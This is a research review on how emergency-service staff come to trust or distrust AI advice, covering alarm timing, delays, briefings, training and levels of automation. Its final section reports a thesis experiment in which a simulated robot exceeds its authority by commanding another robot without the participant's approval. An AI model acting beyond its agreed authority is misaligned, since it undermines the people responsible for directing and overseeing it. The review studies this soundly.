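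In *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems*, Abe and Richardson (2005) then varied the speed (40, 60 and 70 miles per hour) and the distance to the car ahead. They report that the promptness of the alarm influenced trust more than the improvement in braking it brought about. Drivers considered an alarm late if it came after they had begun to brake. In *The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems*, a thesis of five studies, Abe (2005) attributes the loss of trust to a mismatch between when drivers expect an alarm and when it comes.

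Drivers judged whether an alarm was late by their own actions, so the same alarm could be prompt for a driver who reacts slowly and late for one who reacts quickly. One remedy is to time the alarm to each driver's reaction speed. *Potential benefits of an adaptive forward collision warning system* reports a test of this with 45 drivers. Drivers were safer with both the adjusted alarm and an ordinary one, but the cautious drivers, who kept a long following distance anyway, did not prefer the adjusted one.

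Low trust also protected drivers when the alarm malfunctioned. *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2006) reports that drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false one and were unaffected when an alarm failed to sound. Drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to the false alarm and reacted late when the alarm was missing. Drivers with higher trust also tended to brake later. An emergency service that makes its AI faster should therefore expect its staff to depend on it more, and should plan for outages.

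Members of emergency teams probably also judge advice by their own decisions. On some calls in the Copenhagen trial, the dispatcher had probably recognised the cardiac arrest before the warning appeared. To that dispatcher, a correct warning would have seemed unnecessary, like an alarm that sounds when a driver is already braking.

Other parts of the driving research apply less well to emergency response. A driver sees within seconds whether a collision warning was right, but a commander may never learn whether the AI's advice was. Braking is also one person's reflex, whereas several people act on advice in an emergency, at different times. If the AI recommends four engines just after the dispatcher has sent two, the advice is late for the dispatcher but still useful to the incident commander, who can call for two more. A late warning that confirms a decision may also help a dispatcher who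 was unsure of it.

Advice that comes after a person's own judgement need not lower trust, provided the person can still use it. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants always answered before they saw the recommendation, and a correct recommendation still raised trust by 1.2 points when their first answer had been right. Unlike drivers who were already braking, these participants could still change their answer.

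Counting every late but correct answer as a complete failure is therefore the pessimistic case. Late answers can instead have their own weight, c, so that trust falls by cT after each one. With 60% of answers right and on time, 20% right but late and 20% wrong, and with a and b as before, T settles at 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.2c + 0.04). This is 0.43 again if c equals b, 0.50 if c is half of b, and 0.60 if people disregard late answers (c = 0). The driving studies suggest that c is above zero, at least where people act fast and alone. A service that logs trust, arrival times and correctness can estimate c for its own staff by comparing how trust changes after late advice and after wrong advice.

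### Slow advice that still arrives in time

Advice is slow if it takes a long time to appear, and late if it arrives after the person has decided or too late to change the outcome. A flood forecast that takes 40 minutes to compute may still leave a whole day to evacuate, while a cardiac-arrest alert that takes ten seconds too long may be useless. Slow advice can affect trust even when it arrives in time, because people draw conclusions from the wait.

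*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In most of them, participants imagined a job such as sales planning and read that an algorithm or a colleague had produced a prediction "immediately" or "after a long pause". They judged slow algorithms to be less accurate than fast ones, but slow colleagues to be more accurate. The effect for algorithms was small. In one study, slow algorithmic predictions scored 4.69 out of 7 for accuracy and fast ones 4.91, while slow human predictions scored 4.85 and fast ones 3.34.

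People still preferred fast predictions when money was involved. In the last study, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each with a stated computing time of either 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They chose three predictions and earned a small bonus for each one that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices. In another football study, where each person saw only slow or only fast predictions, the fast predictions' lead in rated quality grew from 0.44 points at the first prediction to 0.78 at the twelfth. Dispatchers who use a slow tool on every shift might therefore mind the delay more over time.

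Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, tested how trust changes when people have to wait for a partner's help. Participants had to identify the emotion on a face. For each face, a partner (an AI, a robot or a person) announced how long it would need, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the participant then chose whether to hand over the question or answer it alone. The longer the announced wait, the less people trusted the partner and the less often they handed over the question. This was true of 100 people online and, more weakly, of 19 students who sat opposite a small robot. Participants never saw the partner's answers, so they had little besides the waiting time on which to judge it.

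*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt et al., 2026) seems to contradict all this. In the study, 240 Americans did three tasks with a chatbot, such as inventing a slogan or advising a colleague who can't concentrate at home. Each participant waited either 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every answer to start, and the same model produced the answers in all three groups. Participants rated the answers as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11), and as less useful after 2 seconds (6.19) than after 9 (6.44).

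The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the delay made no measurable difference to trust. Average ratings of the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant" ranged from 5.80 to 6.19 across conditions, with no reliable difference. Participants did find slower answers more thoughtful and somewhat more useful.

The most likely reason that a wait looked like a good sign in one study and a bad one in the other is how hard people think the task is for a machine. Efendić and colleagues found that people see a delay as a sign of effort, whether a person or an algorithm makes the prediction. But 79% of participants thought that forecasting sales is easy for an algorithm, and they gave it no credit for effort on an easy task. When the researchers said that a prediction was very difficult because little information was available, people rated slow predictions as more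 accurate than fast ones. People probably think that inventing a slogan or advising a colleague is hard for a computer. Of the 140 participants who noticed the chatbot's delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

Participants in the chatbot study could also read and judge a full answer, while those in the forecasting studies saw only a number or nothing. None of these studies combined a real wait with a deliberate change in task difficulty, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

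If this is right, a dispatcher will forgive a delay in a smoke forecast more easily than a delay in finding the nearest free engine, which people expect a computer to do at once. Neither study set a deadline, though. Tan and colleagues warn that even small artificial waits could be risky or erode trust in time-critical settings such as healthcare. Some of their participants also blamed the wait on a technical fault, most often when it lasted 20 seconds. Dispatchers on a busy night are likely to be less patient than people writing a slogan at home.

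A deliberate delay can help if it comes after the advice, when people have something to check. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested two kinds of 10-second delay on people answering questions with an AI's help. When a participant's last trust rating was below 5 out of 10, the screen showed "The AI is thinking..." before the advice appeared. This did not make people better at accepting correct advice. When the rating was above 8, participants saw the advice at once but had to wait 10 seconds before they could decide. They then accepted less wrong advice and made more accurate decisions. On an emergency call, a 10-second wait would use up half the time that the Copenhagen warning could have saved.

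### A fast assistant against an accurate one

More accurate systems often need more time, so a service may have to choose between speed and accuracy. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to compare a fast AI with a slower, more accurate one. Seventeen people watched dim, night-time footage from a simulated drone and had 2.5 seconds to judge whether each object on the ground was a target and press a button. A marker on the object turned red or blue to show the AI's classification. The fast AI responded at once and was right 78% of the time, while the slow one took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

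When the assistant was right, people were right in 87.1% of cases with the fast assistant and 90.3% with the slow one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2% and 61.1%, respectively. Weighted by how often each assistant was right, people's overall accuracy was roughly 79% with the fast assistant, about one point above the 78% it would have scored alone, and roughly 87% with the slow one, about three points below the 90% it would have scored alone.

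Baker and colleagues explain the result by arguing that instant advice leads to "blind compliance", while a short delay lets people form their own view first. The effect of the delay is plausible, but "blind compliance" overstates the result, because people who blindly followed wrong advice on a two-way choice would have been right 0% of the time, not 50%.

Another explanation is possible. The slow AI gave its opinion at most 1.6 seconds, and sometimes only 0.9 seconds, before the deadline. Some participants may have pressed the button before the marker changed colour, in which case the AI's wrong advice could not have misled them. That advice would be late in the strict sense, because it came after they had acted.

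Team performance was also calculated by pooling the recorded decisions of people who had never worked together. Under wrong advice, these hypothetical teams of eight reached 74% with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one. The fast AI's errors tended to mislead the same people on the same objects, so colleagues could not outvote them. This is a concern for control rooms, because a wrong recommendation on everyone's screen removes the independence that makes a second opinion useful. However, the calculation does not account for how team members might have influenced each other by talking.

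Despite the paper's title, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions, not their trust in the AI. The slow assistant was also more accurate, so the better results with it could come from its accuracy, its delay or both. The paper describes its six blocks of trials in two incompatible ways, once as three for each assistant and once as three for each level of workload. To separate the effects of speed and accuracy, an experiment would need to test fast and slow assistants at both higher and lower accuracy. It would also need a trust rating after each block and a record of which decisions came before the advice.

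## Setting expectations before the first incident

The update rule describes how a person's trust changes once they see results. It starts from initial trust, the trust a person has before seeing this AI perform. Two commanders in the same service can have very different levels of initial trust, and if major incidents are rare, the difference may last for months.

### Where initial trust comes from

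People differ in how much they trust machines in general. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 Americans rated their trust in automation from 1 to 5, then used an AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. For each extra point on the scale, participants began a task expecting the AI to be right 8.4 percentage points more often.

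Expectations also carried over between tasks. Each extra 10 points in people's estimate of the AI's accuracy at the end of one task added about 3 points to their estimate at the start of the next, although its actual accuracy was 30% on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. A dispatcher who is happy with a system's live transcripts may therefore extend some of that trust to its dispatch recommendations before seeing how accurate they are.

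People may even trust an AI more than a colleague at first. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, people sided with an AI adviser 83% of the time and with a human one 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, though, not trained professionals.

Members of a team formed on the spot have no shared history, so they begin with a provisional trust that researchers call swift trust. They base this trust on what they already know about that kind of teammate, who sent the teammate, and what they can see at a glance. Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues studied swift trust over four days in a former department store in Bristol (*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, 2024). Their 22 participants were 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter. Each searched a floor of about 200 square metres for imaginary gas leaks with two small, unfamiliar wheeled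 robots. Participants scanned ten codes with a tablet and had to call a robot over to finish the check at five of them. None of the participants suspected that experimenters were driving the robots by remote control.

In interviews, one participant dismissed the robots as toys. Another thought the blue robot moved at half the speed of the red one, although they were identical models and moved at about the same speed. A third assumed that the university would not have brought in a machine it expected to fail. Fire crews may likewise trust an AI because their own service chose it, which is a good reason only if the service tested it well.

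Swift trust was easy to damage. For half the participants, the robots stopped answering calls for three minutes, and the tablet showed only that there might be a communications problem and that the robot was unavailable. These participants reported lower trust afterwards than the others and sent the robots about 35 messages each, compared with 12. One blamed the first refusals on a signal fault but began to doubt the robots' integrity after three or four. When the robots came back, only some participants regained part of their trust. The briefing had covered the task and the controls. A warning that the robots might become unavailable, and would then continue their own search, could have limited the damage, but the experiment did not test this.

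A service can choose an AI's apparent rank and manner more freely than its reputation. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) describes an experiment in which volunteers guided aircraft past a danger zone while an AI teammate suggested routes. The study recruited 32 volunteers and analysed data from 31. The teammate had either a human face and a spoken greeting or a machine-like picture and no voice. It carried one, two or three stars, and the participants held two. All six versions had the same error rates. In easy missions, according to the fitted model, participants accepted about 41% of the advice from a one-star human-like teammate, 31% from a three-star human-like one and 23% from a three-star machine-like one.

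The result for rank is shaky. After each mission, participants rated the teammate from 1 (follower) to 7 (leader), and all six versions averaged between 3.75 and 3.95, so the stars evidently didn't make participants feel outranked. The analysis also seems to treat 8,195 decisions as independent, although only 31 people made them, which overstates the certainty of every comparison. The effect of human likeness is somewhat more believable because participants clearly noticed the difference between the two kinds of teammate. Gall and Stanton use "trust" to mean accepting advice, which is reliance. Even so, a face and a voice probably made people rely more on advice that was no better, and there is little reason to want that in a control room.

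### How long a difference in initial trust lasts

Suppose two commanders receive the same advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time. One starts with a trust of 0.9 and the other with 0.3, a gap of 0.6. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 as before, a success raises the sceptic's trust more, and a failure lowers the enthusiast's trust more, so the gap shrinks either way. A success leaves 90% of it and a failure leaves 80%. On average, the share of the gap that remains after each recommendation is

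0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88

After five recommendations 53% of the gap remains, and after six 46%, so it halves about every five to six recommendations.

| Recommendations so far | Enthusiast | Sceptic who sees the results | Gap between them | Sceptic who never looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

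How fast the gap closes depends on a and b. With values of 0.05 and 0.06, which are closer to the changes that Yang and colleagues measured, the gap halves after about 13 recommendations. Slow learning would fit the findings of Biswas and colleagues, whose participants changed their beliefs in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as they should have according to probability theory.

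Initial trust hardly matters after the first few days for call-takers who see dozens of recommendations in a shift and learn the outcomes. A commander who gets one recommendation a month would need more than five months to halve the gap at the faster rate and more than a year at the slower one.

The sceptic who never looks at the advice sees none of its successes or failures, so their trust stays at 0.3 however good the AI is. The gap in trust still narrows from 0.60 to 0.37, but only because the enthusiast's trust falls to 0.67. Reading the advice would not be enough to change the sceptic's trust, since Jones and colleagues found that people who never learn the outcome cannot tell a good adviser from a bad one.

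An early failure can make a fairly trusting person stop consulting the AI for good. For example, a commander might start with trust at 0.6 and consult the AI only while trust is at least 0.5. If the first recommendation is wrong, which has a one-in-five chance, trust drops to 0.48. The commander then stops consulting the AI, so trust stays at 0.48, although more experience would have brought it to about 0.67. If the first recommendation is right and the second wrong, trust rises to 0.64 and then falls to 0.51, so the commander keeps consulting the AI. Someone who starts at 0.9 would stop this early only if the first three recommendations were all wrong, which has a chance of less than 1%.

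The cut-off of 0.5 is invented, and over enough incidents a bad run would push almost anyone below it. There is little direct evidence of lasting disuse. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) confirmed that people use an AI less after seeing it make more errors, and found no significant difference in use between errors on easy tasks and errors on hard ones. The experiment did not follow people for long enough to show whether they return to the AI. In Bristol, participants did go back to calling the robots after the outage, but they had no other way to finish the shared checks, whereas a commander can do without the AI.

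### Too much trust at the start

High initial trust also has drawbacks when the automation is weak. In *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013) analysed a simulated urban search in which pairs of operators watched camera feeds from 24 robots and marked victims on a map. The robots chose their own routes, but operators could take over and steer any of them. Each pair completed three 25-minute searches, with 34 victims to find in each.

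Operators steered more in the later searches, and many said this was because the route planner kept sending robots back to places they had already covered. The operators who steered least found the fewest victims, while those who steered most found no more than the middle group and felt more time pressure.

Nobody measured how much the operators trusted the planner, so we can't conclude that those who steered least started out trusting it too much. Gao and colleagues built a simulation in which lower trust leads to more steering, then looked for settings that reproduced each group's behaviour. They chose an initial trust of 95% for the operators who steered least, 60% for the middle group and 15% for those who steered most. The simulated number of victims found came within 2.3% of the real one.

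They also let trust change at a different speed in each group, with a time constant of 90 minutes for the most trusting operators and 30 minutes for the least trusting. If trust follows an ordinary exponential lag, the most trusting operators' trust would have moved only about a quarter of the way towards matching what they were seeing by the end of a 25-minute search. With two adjustable settings per group, a close fit is weak evidence that initial trust caused the difference. Some operators may have steered little because they found it hard while watching so many cameras.

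*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* reports an experiment in which researchers primed three groups of operators to trust the scheduling software to different degrees before simulated missions. People who often played video games tended to overtrust the software, and gamers primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more. This supports lowering the expectations of people who overtrust the software, but giving the same message to a team of sceptics could worsen their undertrust.

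### Asking first, then briefing

A service therefore needs to know what its staff expect before it decides what to tell them. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes a short trust survey before a mission, followed by training on what the robot can do and where it may fail. Because people interpret the same survey words differently, Webb and Hunt advise whoever runs the survey to define the terms. They leave open whether the training works best hours, days or weeks ahead. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) similarly proposes that briefings for medical teams set out the AI's role, scope and known limits. Both proposals rest on reasoning, and neither paper compares briefed teams with unbriefed ones.

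Two recent experiments compare briefings. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) divided 60 people into three groups before a simulated aerial search with an AI-controlled aircraft. One group read a six-page description of the AI, another flew a practice round with it, and the third learned only what it was for and how to command it. The groups scored almost the same over four rounds (1,287, 1,295 and 1,275 points).

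Their behaviour differed more. Readers of the description controlled the AI more directly and left the dangerous work to its sturdier aircraft. This cautious approach rarely lost many points but also ruled out the highest scores. Eight of the 20 said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. People who had practised with the AI were more willing to let it run by itself. Others avoided that mode because they did not understand it and would not experiment once points were at stake. Participants most often said it was useful to know how the AI chose its targets and what it did better or worse than they did, while most found its formulas useless.

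Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a written description with practice, which seems sensible for emergency teams too. But the experiment cannot show how either affected initial trust, because participants rated their trust only after the last round.

### Stating error rates by type of incident

A briefing can give the AI's accuracy separately for each kind of incident or advice, which would have helped the commander in the invented log. It also has to explain what each figure measures. If dispatchers in Copenhagen had heard only that the model catches 85% of cardiac arrests, they would probably have trusted each warning far too much, because most warnings were false.

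Reliable figures for the AI's accuracy are hard to get. A vendor's figures may come from another city with different callers and buildings, and a service's own may rest on very few incidents. If the AI was right in 16 of 20 warehouse fires, its true accuracy on such fires could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. An honest briefing would give the count as well as the percentage.

It is also uncertain how much people take in. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to an AI that assesses skin lesions. One group saw no examples, one saw examples where the AI was confident, one saw examples where it was unconfident, and one saw one of each. The fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's answer a lot. Everyone then rated their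 trust in 15 of the AI's predictions.

Whether the examples were good or bad made no difference. Participants who learned about the limitation rated individual predictions differently from those who saw no examples, but not consistently across the analyses. Overall trust in the system did not differ between these two groups once the researchers controlled for traits such as a general tendency to trust. Ventura's team did not test error rates by type of case, which would be more useful for deciding when to doubt the AI than a general warning about blurred images.

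Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. But the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%. The difference was large only for the gap between people's ratings and the AI's accuracy, where the cases explained roughly 31% of the variation and the introduction roughly 3%. That gap would vary between sets of cases even if everyone gave the same rating, because the AI's accuracy differed from set to set. Participants also never learned the correct diagnoses, which probably explains why their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that experience matters more than a briefing, or that a briefing is enough.

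### Showing a failure in training

When the AI fails in training, nobody gets hurt, an instructor can explain what went wrong, and the crew can practise overriding the advice. Shaikh and Eppich recommend exposing medical teams to AI errors in simulation for these reasons. Training also makes up for the rarity of real incidents. If a crew receives ten recommendations in a day of exercises and learns the outcome of each, the gap between the enthusiast and the sceptic shrinks from 0.60 to 0.17. The commander who receives one recommendation a month would need most of a year to get the same result.

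The objection is that seeing the AI fail in training also reduces trust. People who see more errors use an AI less, so a commander who starts at 0.6 could drop below the cut-off in the classroom as easily as at a fire. Instructors may make this worse by picking dramatic errors. A course where the AI is wrong in two of four cases teaches people that it is right half the time.

Instructors can reduce the risk by placing the failure after several successes and keeping the proportion of failures close to the AI's real record. If they want extra failures for practice, they should tell crews and show them the real record. Crews also have to keep using the AI for the rest of the exercise so that their last experience of it isn't the error. This advice follows from the update rule and common sense, but it still needs a trial that compares crews who saw a failure in training with crews who did not,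 and checks months later who still consults the AI.

### Running the AI silently first

In a silent trial, which hospitals often call shadow mode, the AI processes real incidents while staff work without seeing its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in which radiologists could not see the AI's results, which the team later used to choose settings and prepare safety documents. Emergency dispatch particularly needs such trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a research review, found mostly models built and tested on past data, so for many dispatch tools a silent trial would be the first test on live calls.

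A silent trial gives the service its own error rates for the briefing. It also shows how often advice would have come too late and what staff decide unaided, without taking up their time. The main limit of a silent trial, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, is that it cannot directly establish whether the AI would save staff time, although it can measure accuracy, delays and technical faults on incoming cases.

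A silent trial can also take a long time. The Copenhagen model processed about 70 confirmed cardiac arrests a month, so collecting 100 would take about six weeks. A centre with a tenth of the calls would need more than a year, and longer for anything rarer. During the trial, staff don't see useful warnings, although in Copenhagen even the warnings they did see made little difference. Silent trials also have no standard length. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in healthcare, notes that they vary widely and lack formal guidance. A service should decide beforehand how many incidents of each type it needs and what error rate would stop the launch.

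A silent trial does not build trust by itself, because the staff don't see the AI's advice during the trial. To change their expectations, the service has to review the incidents with them afterwards, comparing the AI's advice with what the crew did and what happened, and including its successes as well as its errors. People may learn less from reading about an incident than from living through it, so ten reviewed cases could change trust less than ten live ones. The results also apply only to the version tested, so if the vendor updates the model before launch, the briefing will describe a different version from the one the team will use.

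## Choosing how much the AI may do by itself

Briefings and training change what people expect of an AI. An emergency service can also limit the harm from wrong expectations by deciding which steps the AI carries out and which are left to a person.

### Four stages and ten levels

Engineers often describe this choice with a model from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A ten-level scale, which dates back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 work, grades how much the machine does. The table applies the scale to the apartment fire.

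| Level | What the AI does | In the apartment fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The dispatcher works out which engines to send |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Shows every engine on duty |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Shows the six engines that can arrive soonest |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Recommends four particular engines |
| 5 | Carries it out if a person approves | Sends the four when the dispatcher presses a key |
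| 6 | Carries it out unless a person stops it in time | Sends them after 15 seconds unless the dispatcher stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Sends them and shows the order on screen |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Sends them and keeps a log that the dispatcher can open |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | Sends them and reports only what its rules count as important |
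| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | Sends them, and the dispatcher cannot step in |

The difference between level 5 and level 6 is whether the AI acts when the dispatcher doesn't respond. If the dispatcher is busy with another caller, the engines stay in the station at level 5 and leave at level 6.

One AI can work at different levels in different stages. In the apartment fire, it might transcribe all eleven calls without asking anyone (level 7), group them into one incident and tell the dispatcher (level 7), recommend four engines (level 4), and send them once the dispatcher approves (level 5). Calling this "a level 5 system" would hide the fact that nobody approved the grouping. If two of the eleven callers were describing a second fire in the next street, the dispatcher would be approving a plan that was sensible for one fire when there were two.

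The scale fits the choosing and acting stages better than the first two, where it matters more whether staff can still access the raw data, such as the audio of each call.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) used a similar eight-level scale to design displays for supervising uncrewed naval boats. Two naval experts tried one display that used only level 4 and another that used only level 6, and preferred neither in every situation. The researchers then mixed the levels, and two more experts assessed the result. The mixed design gathers and interprets sensor data, ranks the possible actions and gives reasons. It makes routine manoeuvres without approval, but not safety-critical ones. Four experts' opinions are weak evidence, though mixing levels suits a control room.

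In that design, an action labelled "human-approved" also goes ahead if nobody vetoes it before a visible countdown runs out. This would be risky in an emergency, because a commander who spent the countdown talking on the radio would not have approved the action.

Some researchers reject level scales, arguing that the scales treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix the division of work in advance. The National Academies cite the replies that levels can change during a task and that they give researchers a systematic way to study how automation affects people. For an emergency service, the scale is useful mainly because using it requires someone to write down who does what at each stage.

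### What people lose when the AI does more

The main evidence on the effects of higher levels of automation is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey. More automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood less of what was going on. Both problems were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

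Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The National Academies describe several causes: people are poor at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong, the other jobs that automation frees them to do take their attention, and they lose practice. Better software fails less often, but it also leaves people less ready to take over when it does. A dispatcher who has let software pick the engines for a year may have to take over during a flood without being sure which engines are free or which roads are open.

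A made-up example shows how the two effects balance. Suppose dispatchers send the right engines in 90% of incidents when a working AI only recommends, and in 95% when it chooses and sends them itself. When the AI fails, they get 80% right in the first arrangement and 50% in the second. The higher level gains 5 points in normal incidents and loses 30 in failures. If f is the share of incidents in which the AI fails, the two arrangements are equal when

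5(1 − f) = 30f

which gives f = 1/7. Below one failure in seven incidents, the higher level does better on average. But the average treats all incidents alike, and an AI is more likely to fail in large, unusual incidents, where a mistake costs most.

Some researchers doubt that the trade-off holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), looked for it among nuclear power plant operators in a realistic simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect. The simulator result is relevant here because a dispatch centre, with trained staff and written procedures, is more like a nuclear control room than a typical laboratory task. A service should therefore treat the loss of readiness as a likely risk. It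 can measure that risk by switching the AI off during an exercise and comparing the results with those of staff who never had it.

Regular manual work is the best-supported remedy. The National Academies cite studies in which periods of manual control kept operators more engaged and preserved their skills. For example, dispatchers could choose which engines to send without the AI's help for part of each week. Other remedies are less effective. Intermediate levels of automation keep people better informed than full automation does, but generally not well enough to take over smoothly. On-screen explanations help only people who are already looking at the screen.

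How much the AI may do by itself can change during an incident. The few studies of who should make that change have generally favoured the operator over the system. A busy operator may have no time to do it, so a control room could give the job to a supervisor who isn't taking calls.

### Information alone, or a recommendation as well

If the problems begin when the AI starts to choose, a cautious service might let it only organise information. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with letting the AI also recommend treatments for badly injured children. They first asked 19 physicians what such an AI should show. Seventeen wanted recommended treatments, and only three wanted to know how well the model performed.

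The experiment took place online, with 34 doctors and a nurse practitioner from six American health systems. Each participant worked through 12 cases based on real patients. In each case, a recorded voice took about 90 seconds to give the ambulance crew's report and the examination findings. Participants had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, neurosurgery or certain other treatments. The researchers chose difficult cases and scored only the decisions about transfusion and neurosurgery.

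Participants had no AI help in three of the cases. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal values. In the remaining six, the same display also showed a risk level and a recommendation for each of the two treatments once the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that nine of the 12 recommendations each participant saw were right. Participants knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often.

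After the researchers excluded one participant who had technical problems, 816 decisions remained.

| Support | Decisions | Correct, if answered during the recording | Correct, if answered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 204 | 56% | 55% |
| Information only | 204 | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendation | 408 | 64% | 68% |

Overall accuracy was therefore about 56% without AI, between 55% and 65% with information only, and between 64% and 68% with both information and recommendations. After adjusting for differences such as specialty and difficulty, Mastrianni and colleagues found that information and recommendations together multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.80 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone multiplied the odds by 1.26, which could be chance. Adding recommendations to information multiplied them by a further 1.44 (95%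 confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14), which could also be chance. The experiment shows that information and recommendations together beat no AI, but it doesn't establish that recommendations add anything to well-organised information.

The table gives another reason for caution. The two displays were identical until the recording ended, yet answers given before then were right 64% of the time in one condition and 55% in the other. Some of this gap comes from the counting, because if a participant corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation, the answer is counted in the second column of percentages instead of the first. But only 16 answers changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared, so chance or easier cases may explain part of the lead.

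Wrong recommendations rarely misled participants. In 134 of the 408 decisions, the participant had moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the rest, participants were right in 132 of 203 decisions (65%) when the recommendation was correct and in 36 of 71 (51%) when it was wrong. All the wrong recommendations were for borderline decisions, which were harder anyway. In two of the 71 decisions, the participant switched to the wrong answer after seeing the recommendation. In six more, the participant answered for the first time after seeing it and was wrong. The researchers' test found no effect of wrong recommendations on accuracy, but it included the 134 decisions in which nobody saw the recommendation, which would have diluted any effect.

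Undertrust led to more wrong answers than overtrust. When the AI was right and participants were initially wrong, they switched to its advice in 15 of 66 decisions (23%) and kept their wrong answer in the other 51. When the AI was wrong and participants were initially right, they kept their answer in 29 of 31 decisions (94%). On these two measures of appropriate reliance, the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues showed the same pattern, with 10% and 86%. Participants who waited for the AI's recommendations would have been 75% accurate if they had copied every one.

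Afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Many worried that if they went against the AI in a real emergency, colleagues might distrust them, or a court might hold the decision against them if the patient did badly. One surgical resident expected to be more afraid to contradict the AI in real time, because they assumed its makers had trained it to the best standard. In earlier interviews, physicians had raised the same legal concern, especially if the recommendation would stay in the patient's record.

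Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that a recommendation can reduce a doctor's authority while leaving the doctor fully responsible. A system at level 4 formally leaves the person free to disagree, but staff who fear a lawsuit may treat its advice as an order. The researchers want institutions to define each team member's authority and legal protection before adopting such a tool. A fire service that stores every recommendation should likewise tell its commanders how it will judge their decisions to follow or override one when the outcome is bad.

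Participants worried less about the information display, which one expected to be "pretty objective". But a display can mislead by stressing the wrong finding or leaving one out. The researchers suggest that it should also show which information is missing.

### An AI that exceeded its authority

Trust may also suffer when an AI does more than the team has agreed to. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether an AI could repair the damage by giving up some of its authority. Thirty people each led a simulated search of a small town with two software robots. RescueBot explored by itself, while HelperBot took orders from the participant. RescueBot was supposed to ask before using HelperBot.

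About four minutes into the search, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to assist it without asking the participant. The order served the mission, and its only fault was that it bypassed the participant. RescueBot then sent a message promising to do better. For half the participants, it also dropped to a lower level of automation, at which it recommended actions and waited, instead of announcing them as it had before. These participants also got a button that barred RescueBot from using HelperBot.

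| Average trust score | Before the incident | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and reduced authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust fell further under each approach. The drop was slight with the promise alone and larger with the promise plus reduced authority, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

This is weak evidence against handing authority back. Some participants barely noticed the incident, and one wrote that the robots had acted entirely on his or her decisions. The software also slowed from about a tenth of a second per step to more than a second during the mission, and participants complained about slow robots and a chat window that was hard to follow. Both problems could have lowered trust by the end, whichever approach RescueBot used. Kroon suggests that the button may have kept reminding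 people of the incident. Nine of the 15 participants who had the button pressed it, and five of those nine finished the mission with RescueBot's permission restored.

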